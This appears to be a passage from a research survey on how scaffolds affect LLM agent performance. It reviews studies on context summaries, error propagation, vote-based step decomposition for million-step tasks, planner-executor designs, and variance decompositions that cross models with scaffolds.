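|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
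| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

Since the agent and the length of the summary stayed the same, the 22.5-point gap between the first- and last-ranked writers is good evidence that the result depends on the writer. However, the ranking changes with the kind of task. The rank correlation is 0.62 between search and coding, but only 0.26 between coding and office work. Chen and colleagues did not compare these scores with a bare-model diagnostic, so it is unknown whether a short test of state tracking would have identified the best writers.

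The average success rate of 56.7% probably exaggerates how much summaries hurt in normal use. Some coding summaries had to fit in about 230 tokens, and more than 90% of failures came from running out of actions. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes have needed more actions than the original run. The scaffold also called each model about five to twelve times per summary to get the length right, which is more work than most agents do to manage their context.

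The choice of writer mattered more in search, where the best and worst were 30 points apart, than in coding, where they were 15 apart. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent's edits remain in the files, but a search agent's findings exist only in its history. Coding agents that were stopped three quarters of the way through succeeded 72% of the time without a summary and 86% with one. For search agents, the figures were 7% and 35%. This is the same kind of comparison as the Memory Index, and it supports Salle and colleagues' explanation for the small differences on ProgramBench.

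Chen and colleagues sorted the mistakes in the summaries into six types, which the shop example can illustrate.

| Type of error | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | Leaves out an important fact | Omits the name of the function that calculates tax |
| Factual distortion | Contradicts the history | Gives the wrong rule for rounding refunds |
| Premature commitment | Presents a guess as settled | Blames a failed test on rounding, which the agent only suspected |
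| Lost resolution | Drops or reopens a settled question | Asks again whether the shipping file contains prices |
| Progress or state loss | Misreports what is done or still to do | Lists the half-converted invoice file as finished |
| Constraint or goal distortion | Changes or loses a requirement | Tells the agent to convert every file, including the payment file |

GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the twelve models that wrote summaries, labeled the errors without being shown which model had written each summary. Among failed attempts, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when there was a critical omission, and 10.5 points more likely to act on something it hadn't verified when a constraint or goal was distorted. These are only correlations, but they suggest that omissions tend to waste an agent's time and that distortions can misdirect its work.

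### Plans that came from the summary

Many summaries also contain plans. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports that 21 of 29 summarization prompts collected from widely used agent systems included a request for decisions or next steps. The summary's writer has to supply these because they don't appear in the environment's output, and the agent later reads them alongside established facts.

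To see how much harm this does, Min and Chen traced failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. Excluding nine runs of a faulty task left 35 failures. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. The environment's output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted three more. In one case, a friend had asked for certain movie titles, but the summary changed this to an instruction to send the whole list, and the agent sent it.

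Entries without support were correct 91% of the time, compared with 92% for supported ones. Language models did the tracing, and the 35 failures came from only ten task scenarios. The results show that agents often act on what the summary's writer added, but not that every such entry caused the failure.

Min and Chen then used a separate model, Jev, to remove unsupported entries. The table shows average success, followed in parentheses by pass^3, the percentage of tasks solved in all three attempts. Each agent wrote its own summaries.

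| Benchmark | Agent | Full history | Summaries | Summaries after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1 (78.6) | 76.8 (64.3) | 82.1 (73.2) |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 85.3 (73.8) | 74.8 (55.4) | 78.0 (62.5) |
| OfficeBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1 (75.8) | 78.9 (68.4) | 80.0 (73.7) |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 82.1 (72.6) | 84.2 (74.7) | 83.2 (76.8) |

In three of the four cases, summaries lowered pass^3 about twice as much as they lowered average success. An evaluation that reported only the average would have missed much of the damage to reliability. Removing unsupported entries raised pass^3 in every case. But when each agent's own model chose which entries to remove, pass^3 was lower than with no removal in three of the four. A model that adds doubtful plans to a summary may not be good at spotting them afterward.

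In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the checker better evidence. While one model call writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. The checker then tests whether the summary contains the facts and plans the agent relied on in those steps, and the scaffold repairs the summary if it doesn't. In one run without this check, a summary turned an edit to a single file into an instruction to change every file, and the agent followed it and broke the code. With its full history, the agent would have left the other files alone, so comparing the summary with steps taken with that history could have exposed the error.

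The check raised success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points across two models, two benchmarks and several thresholds. Letting the agent continue without the check left accuracy about the same. Checkers with two or three billion parameters gave most of the benefit, so with this kind of evidence the checker apparently doesn't need to be a strong model.

The agent's own model still mattered. On SWE-bench Verified, with summaries every 4,000 tokens, the larger model led the smaller one by 6.2 points without the check and 6.0 points with it. At 8,000 tokens, the check reduced the lead from 17.6 points to 11.4.

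## Experiments with planning and division into small steps

A planner-executor scaffold can fail because the plan is bad or because the model carries out a good plan badly, and most benchmark results don't show which happened. Starting with an experiment that gives the model the plan makes the others easier to interpret.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −30, the correct replies are 12 and then −18. The model didn't have to decide what to do next, and its last total was still in the prompt.

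Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the p^s rule, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, which a one-step test would not have shown because most models had almost the same first-turn score.

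To find out why models did worse in later turns, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run continued. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, while smaller ones did worse than at the start. The models, including the largest, were less accurate when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to contain more of them.

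Thinking before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 thinking models, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewards success, or because the prompt leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Ordinary models still did worse as errors accumulated, even when they wrote out their steps.

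Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were all leading models in 2025, yet GPT-5 handled about 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro on this simple task.

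Sinha and colleagues tried some simpler remedies on non-thinking models. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context window. Taking a majority vote at each turn barely helped.

The effect may be common in ordinary agent tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of those from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld, though agents can also repeat mistakes for other reasons. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports more direct evidence from state-tracking tasks, where an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

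### Whether to clean up the record

If mistakes in the record lead to more mistakes, a scaffold could simply remove them. Research from 2026 suggests that this can backfire.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that recording a failed move makes the model more likely to play it if the model would never have chosen it otherwise. If the move was a mistake the model was already likely to make, recording it makes that mistake less likely, though the model may still repeat it. This is a reason for some caution about experiments that inject artificial errors, because the model might never have made those errors itself. The study tested games, not tool calls.

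Removing a mistake from the record also doesn't undo its effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, after they had stored a wrong value, then edited the record and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Changing the record to falsely show the agent entering the correct value lowered the share from 50% with the unedited record to 44%, even though the correct value was now in the prompt.

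They also tested this on AppWorld by changing whether a message reported that a database update had succeeded. When the update had not happened, task success was 45% if the message reported failure and 28% if it reported success. When the update had happened, reporting success instead of failure raised task success from 38% to 49%. The models that continued the tasks mostly inherited another model's mistakes, so this isn't a direct test of self-conditioning. But it shows the risk for the online shop. If the agent has converted the payment file by mistake, a record that hides the mistake leaves the file broken and gives the agent less reason to check it.

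In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) looked at which parts of a long task fail. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records in each run. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far and add two numbers, or report that it had seen the record before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one count in the history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the correct count appeared before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

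That reminder came from software that had the correct answer, whereas an agent's own notes may be wrong. Even an accurate list of the records seen so far, which made the model somewhat better at spotting repeats, caused counting errors in every run.

Stronger models also carry errors forward. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common problem was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier, and forgetting was less common. Careful thinking about the current step can't help much if the input is already wrong, so it would be better to catch errors before they reach the next step.

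### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a scaffold called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

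MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure. Under this procedure, the model should move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with the move and the new positions, which the software passes to the next call as text, without the rest of the history.

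The scaffold prompts the model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format rather than trying to repair them, because they often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong.

To see how well voting works, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The votes are independent. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes and n + k right ones, that sequence of votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, whatever n is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the same ratio holds for the total chances of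 a wrong and a right result. These add up to 1, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a million steps with p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance.

| Per-step accuracy (p) | Lead needed (k) | Chance of no errors | Average votes per step |
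|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 99% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 98% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 96% | 210 |
| 0.5 | none is enough | practically 0 | – |

At p = 0.5, voting doesn't help, because the wrong answer is as likely to win as the right one, however large a lead is required. Above 0.5, an engineer can get very different models to finish the task by adjusting the required lead, though at different costs. If the lead is fixed at three, the chance of finishing is 99.9% at p = 0.999 but practically zero at p = 0.9.

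Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by testing several on randomly selected single moves. Error rates barely changed as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the team expected gpt-4.1-mini to cost less for the whole run and calculated that a lead of three would be enough. In the full run, gpt-4.1-mini made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Long-range state tracking therefore stopped mattering here, because no call had to follow more than one change. A test of how well gpt-4.1-mini keeps track of disks over hundreds of moves would have predicted the result poorly. The model still had to apply the procedure once and copy out the new positions correctly, and a short test of that step predicted how much voting the full task would need. As in the third claim from the first section, a different diagnostic had become the useful one.

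### When votes share the same mistake

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that a wrong first vote doesn't make a wrong second vote more likely. This was largely true of gpt-4.1-mini. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong in both. In the full run, though, its first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been by chance. Discarding long or malformed replies made this less common. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the sample wrong answers for that move, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and taken disk 14, instead of disk 2, to be on top.

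On any step where the model is wrong more than half the time, voting makes an error more likely. With p = 0.4 and a lead of three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. If there were one such step in a million, a test on 10,000 random moves would have about a 1% chance of including it, so a high average accuracy can't rule one out. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that in large groups, adding voters can reduce the group's error to zero when errors are independent, but some error remains however many voters there are when errors are correlated.

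Correlated errors may also explain why voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. All the votes in a turn were based on the same growing history, including its earlier mistakes, and the model answered without writing out any steps. MAKER used a clean prompt for each vote and let the model work through the move in writing.

Errors at different steps can depend on each other too. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a decision about sales tax into five parts, such as classifying the product and finding the right country and rate. A wrong classification can make the later parts wrong. The paper points out that multiplying the five accuracies can underestimate the overall accuracy if errors cluster in the same difficult cases, or overestimate it if passing work between calls creates new errors.

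MAKER also had conditions that ordinary tasks rarely offer. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the steps were known in advance. The current positions and previous move contained everything a call needed, and two correct answers always matched exactly. In the shop example, two correct edits to the invoice file could use different code, so the scaffold couldn't simply count identical replies. The steps might also change if the agent discovered halfway through that a thirteenth file handles prices.

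Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond these conditions by testing multiplication. Calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide a problem, voted on them, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough voting, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. It found its own steps, but multiplication is easy to divide, and each part has one correct answer.

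### Agents that set their own subgoals

In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model divide less tidy tasks into subgoals. Their agent sets a subgoal and keeps the full record of its actions until it decides it has reached that subgoal. It then replaces that part of the record with a summary and sets the next subgoal. It can retrieve the details later if it needs them.

With GPT-4 Turbo, this doubled the average success rate over five sets of tasks, from 21% to 42%. The tasks included stacking blocks and playing text adventures. The gains ranged from none in a task about moving objects between rooms to 50 percentage points in Tyreworld, a simulation of changing a tire. Hu and colleagues used Tyreworld to test the parts of the scaffold separately.

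| Version | Tyreworld success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with full history | 10 |
| Subgoals with full history | 40 |
| Subgoals, no summaries or retrieval | 30 |
| Subgoals and retrieval, no summaries | 30 |
| Subgoals and summaries, no retrieval | 50 |
| Complete HiAgent | 60 |

Setting subgoals accounted for most of the improvement, and shortening the history seems to have added to it. But all the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests there were only about ten tasks, so the difference between 40% and 60% may be just two tasks. Hu and colleagues tested only one model, so we can't tell whether a weaker planner would benefit as much. The same model sets the subgoals, decides when it has reached them and writes the summaries, so poor planning could affect the result at several points.

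### Scaffolds that a stronger model builds

A strong model could also work out the steps once, so that a weaker model only has to follow them. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, gave 11 builders (different models, or the same model with different amounts of reasoning) 195 sample questions and had them write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested the scaffolds on a full set of 3,900 questions. The questions were about what characters believe or want, such as where Anna thinks Ben will look for an object that someone moved while Ben was away.

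On average, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 48.8% to 76.3%, and the best one reached 91.2%. Much of the difference between scaffolds came from how many questions they answered with fixed rules in code instead of the model. The correlation between that share and accuracy was 0.72. One scaffold used rules for practically every question and got 87.9% right, so GPT-5.4-mini's limits hardly affected its accuracy.

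The remaining gaps were mostly in reasoning that the builders could not turn into a fixed procedure. On the set that was easiest to turn into rules, code answered about 94% of the questions and the best scaffolds were nearly perfect. They did worse when the model had to infer a person's goal from ambiguous actions or follow several layers of belief. On one set, the accuracy of the eight strongest scaffolds fell from 99.9% for questions about where something really was to 70% for questions with four layers of belief.

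Qian and colleagues also had five of the builders write scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, and tested a human-designed scaffold on both models. This allows a direct check for decoupling.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Gemini-3.5-flash (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 76.1 | 27.3 |
| Built by the same five models (average) | 75.0 | 87.1 | 12.1 |
| Designed by people | 93.9 | 94.1 | 0.2 |

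The scaffolds built by models removed more than half of the gap, and the one designed by people removed nearly all of it. The gap shrank partly because scaffolds made the stronger model worse. Each of the five builders' scaffolds lowered Gemini's score on at least one of the four sets of questions, usually one it already answered well. The last row is limited evidence of decoupling because it covers only two models and their scores are close to the maximum. The tests also used single questions, so they provide little evidence about long runs.

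The result depended heavily on which model built the scaffold. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 68.1%, and those from the weakest builder averaged 56.3%. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the builder, more reasoning while writing the scaffold raised the average from 71.1% to 85.6%. As with the separate memory agent in an earlier section, the result depended somewhat less on the ability of the model doing the task and more on the ability of another model. But a builder does its work once, while a memory agent has to be right throughout the task.

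### Changing the planner and the executor separately

If planning and executing are different abilities, the best planner may not be the best executor. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested every combination of GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and executor on web tasks. Pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles, so a single ranking of the three would be a poor guide to choosing a pair. The form of the plan also mattered. Gemini in both roles had one of the highest scores when it wrote its plans as pseudocode, a rough imitation of a computer program.

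A better planner can also make the agent do more work. When *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) replaced the planner GPT-OSS-120B with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose but efficiency fell. In one comparison, the average time per task grew from 64 to 215 seconds because the new planner tried many more actions. Under a strict time limit, the stronger planner could lose its advantage.

Training may help with planning in particular. *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of long tasks from the first section, describes Plan-and-Act. Its developers trained the planner separately on examples of workable plans, because language models don't automatically learn to write them, and this recovered much of the lost performance on long web tasks.

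A good plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the model chooses one of four types of plan, and ordinary software passes the task to an executor designed for that type. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 48% with a general-purpose executor to 92% with the specialized ones, but on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified it rose only from 36% to 44%. The models also did not reliably choose the best type of plan, so the scaffold was better at enforcing a choice than at making up for a bad one.

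*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) found something similar with a simulated robot. Storing the plan and preventing the model from departing from it helped most with open-source models on the longer tasks. This would narrow the gap between models if the open-source ones started out behind. But when the plan is wrong, the scaffold will also prevent the model from departing from it.

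## Studies that cross several models with several scaffolds

A crossed study runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. This can show whether the models that do best in one scaffold also do best in the others. The scratchpad comparison of ten models was a simple crossed study, with two scaffolds that differed by one tool.

A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking, as the example of three imaginary models in the first section showed. The true ranking can change only if the scaffold helps some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. The studies in this section didn't also run a bare-model diagnostic, but their results limit how well one could predict rankings. A diagnostic gives each model a single score, so if the models rank differently under two scaffolds, no diagnostic can match both rankings.

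### Splitting a score into parts

A crossed study can treat each score as a sum:

score = mean + model + scaffold + interaction + run noise

The mean is the average of all the scores. The model part is how far a model's average across all the scaffolds is above or below that mean, and the scaffold part is how far a scaffold's average across all the models is above or below it. The interaction is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average score after subtracting the mean, the model part and the scaffold part. Run noise is the difference between a single run's score and the pair's average.

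Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds, one plain and one with a note-taking file, with enough runs to average out random variation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completes in each scaffold.

| | Plain | With notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model Q | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 45 | 65 | 55 |

The model part is −5 for P and +5 for Q, and the scaffold part is −10 without notes and +10 with them. Adding these parts to the average of 55 gives every score exactly (P without notes, for example, scores 55 − 5 − 10 = 40), so there is no interaction. The squares of each part, summed over the four scores, come to 100 for the model and 400 for the scaffold. The scaffold accounts for 80% of the variation and the model for 20%, yet Q leads by 10 points in both scaffolds.

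Now suppose that P gains more from the notes and Q gains less.

| | Plain | With notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model Q | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 45 | 65 | 55 |

The scaffold still accounts for 80% of the variation. But the models now have the same average, so the model part is zero and the other 20% is interaction. Anyone who chose Q for its score in the plain scaffold would have the worse agent after adding notes. So to judge whether rankings carry over from one scaffold to another, we need to compare the interaction with the model part, regardless of the size of the scaffold part.

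An interaction between model and scaffold doesn't always change how the models rank. If the notes raised P by 15 points and Q by 10, the gap between them would only narrow. Noise between runs can also make two models appear to swap ranks, and one run per model-scaffold pair isn't enough to distinguish noise from an interaction.

### Five models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, and ran each task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The agents calculated risk scores from patient records, searched long consultation histories for facts, processed clinical data, and did hospital paperwork in a web browser. The table shows what percentage of the variation in average scores came from each part.

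| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Long histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

On average, differences between models accounted for nearly five times as much variation as the interaction between model and scaffold, so a model's general strength was a fairly good predictor of its rank in any one scaffold. It was the weakest predictor on the clinical data tasks, which the agents rarely completed and where noise between runs was the largest source of variation.

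The long histories come closest of the four to testing external memory, because each was too long for the context window and the agent had to search files for the answer. These are the success rates, in percent, for three of the models.

| Scaffold | Gemma4-26B | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 49 | 67 | 36 |
| OpenClaw | 57 | 83 | 51 |
| Hermes | 57 | 78 | 68 |
| Codex | 77 | 86 | 68 |
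| Claude Code | 78 | 86 | 80 |

Qwen came first in every scaffold. GPT-OSS came second in Hermes and Claude Code, and Gemma came second in the rest. Qwen led GPT-OSS by 31 points in ZeroClaw but by only 6 in Claude Code. The smaller gap comes fairly close to decoupling, though there were only 23 of these tasks.

Many of the differences between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer. On the calculations and long histories, the share of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points for the same model. When Wang and colleagues compared only questions a model had answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. GPT-OSS on the long histories was an exception, so its improvement there didn't come only from answering more questions.

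They also built their own scaffold and tested Qwen and GPT-OSS with one part switched off at a time. With every part on, Qwen completed 44% of the browser tasks and GPT-OSS 18%. Removing the planning tool didn't change Qwen's score but lowered GPT-OSS's by 18 points, to nearly zero. Removing context summarization lowered Qwen's score by 39 points and GPT-OSS's by 17, mostly because the history outgrew the input limit. The planning tool therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from about 44 points to 26, while summarization widened it from about 4 points to 26. A tool that keeps a long run going may help the stronger model most, because that model can do more with the extra steps.

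### Three coding scaffolds with almost the same results

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects in software engineering. It tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, counting one attempt at each. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

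| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Inkling came last in every scaffold. Kimi led GLM in two of them and trailed it in Pi by about four tasks, a gap that could easily be chance. Across all attempts, the task explained 31.7% of the variance in success, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. Dan and colleagues attribute the other 65% to variation between runs of the same task.

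The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM used about 3.6 million in each of the three scaffolds.

### Gaps of up to 48 points

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and similarly capable leading models. Their most striking figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site that runs the same models in several scaffolds. On a set of 50 software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such problems, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium reasoning fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

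These effects are very large, but Sonnet led GPT-5 by exactly 22 points in both scaffolds, so either scaffold would have given a buyer the same comparison between those two models. o4-mini lost more, so the effect of changing scaffolds wasn't the same for every model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 100 software problems with three models that had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. The minimal scaffold had no retries or context compression. The improved scaffold added both and simplified the tool descriptions. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the average success rate over two runs, in percent.

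| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. In six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, the model that led with one scaffold trailed with the other. But three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200, and no lead in the table is larger than five points. With two runs per model-scaffold pair, some of the reversals are probably noise.

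### How 0.3% and 48 points can both be right

The figures differ mainly because the 0.3% is a share of the variance in single outcomes. Most of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck in a particular run, which both largely average out over hundreds of tasks. The table shows the decomposition for average scores in all three studies. The first row is the average over the four kinds of medical task, and the other two rows are calculated from the scores above. All figures are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

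| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Dan and colleagues | 80 | 9 | 11 | part of interaction |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 88 | 9 | part of interaction |

In the second row, the scaffold's share rises from 0.3% to 9%, although the data are the same. The model's share rises in the same proportion and is still about nine times the scaffold's.

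The result also depends on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three closely matched models, which almost guaranteed that the model's share of the variance would be small. On the long histories in the medical study, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only the three models in the earlier table. Closely matched models are hard to rank with a bare-model test in any case, because a small interaction between model and scaffold can reverse a small lead.

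The 48-point gap is also how much one model lost in a scaffold that suited the task badly. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that all suited coding, on tasks their models mostly solved, so there was little room for large differences. The effect of choosing between good scaffolds is probably closer to what they found, but using a scaffold for work it wasn't made for could have a much larger effect.

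### When the scaffold makes the decisions

A scaffold can also take over so much of the task that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own test, which had an agent collect trade records from a simulated data service that returned duplicates and sometimes failed. In the original scaffold, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical records in all five runs of one task.

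When the models had to make these decisions themselves, four still got perfect scores, but GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. So with the original scaffold, the models' results had not depended at all on their own skill at error recovery. The scaffold could replace that skill because the correct procedure was known in advance and software could carry it out, as with the fixed rules that strong models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini in the last section.

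The researchers also tried three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 27 points, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. But each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so a 27-point change is a difference of four tasks. Random variation between runs was about as large as the differences between scaffolds, so the results are compatible with either a strong interaction between model and scaffold or none.

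### How far a ranking carries over

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied a much larger collection of results. They estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank models, using nearly 30,000 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, along with a smaller dataset. In this kind of analysis, reliability is the share of the variance relevant to ranking that comes from lasting differences between the models:

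reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models. T and S measure how much the models' relative success depends on the task and on the scaffold, respectively. R is the remaining variation, and t and s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. The formula omits the scaffold's overall effect because it moves every model by the same amount.

Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s), but only adding scaffolds shrinks S/s. If M and S are equal, reliability with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are. With eight scaffolds, the limit rises to about 0.89.

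Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents (a model in a particular scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, the web browsing test where reliability was lowest, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

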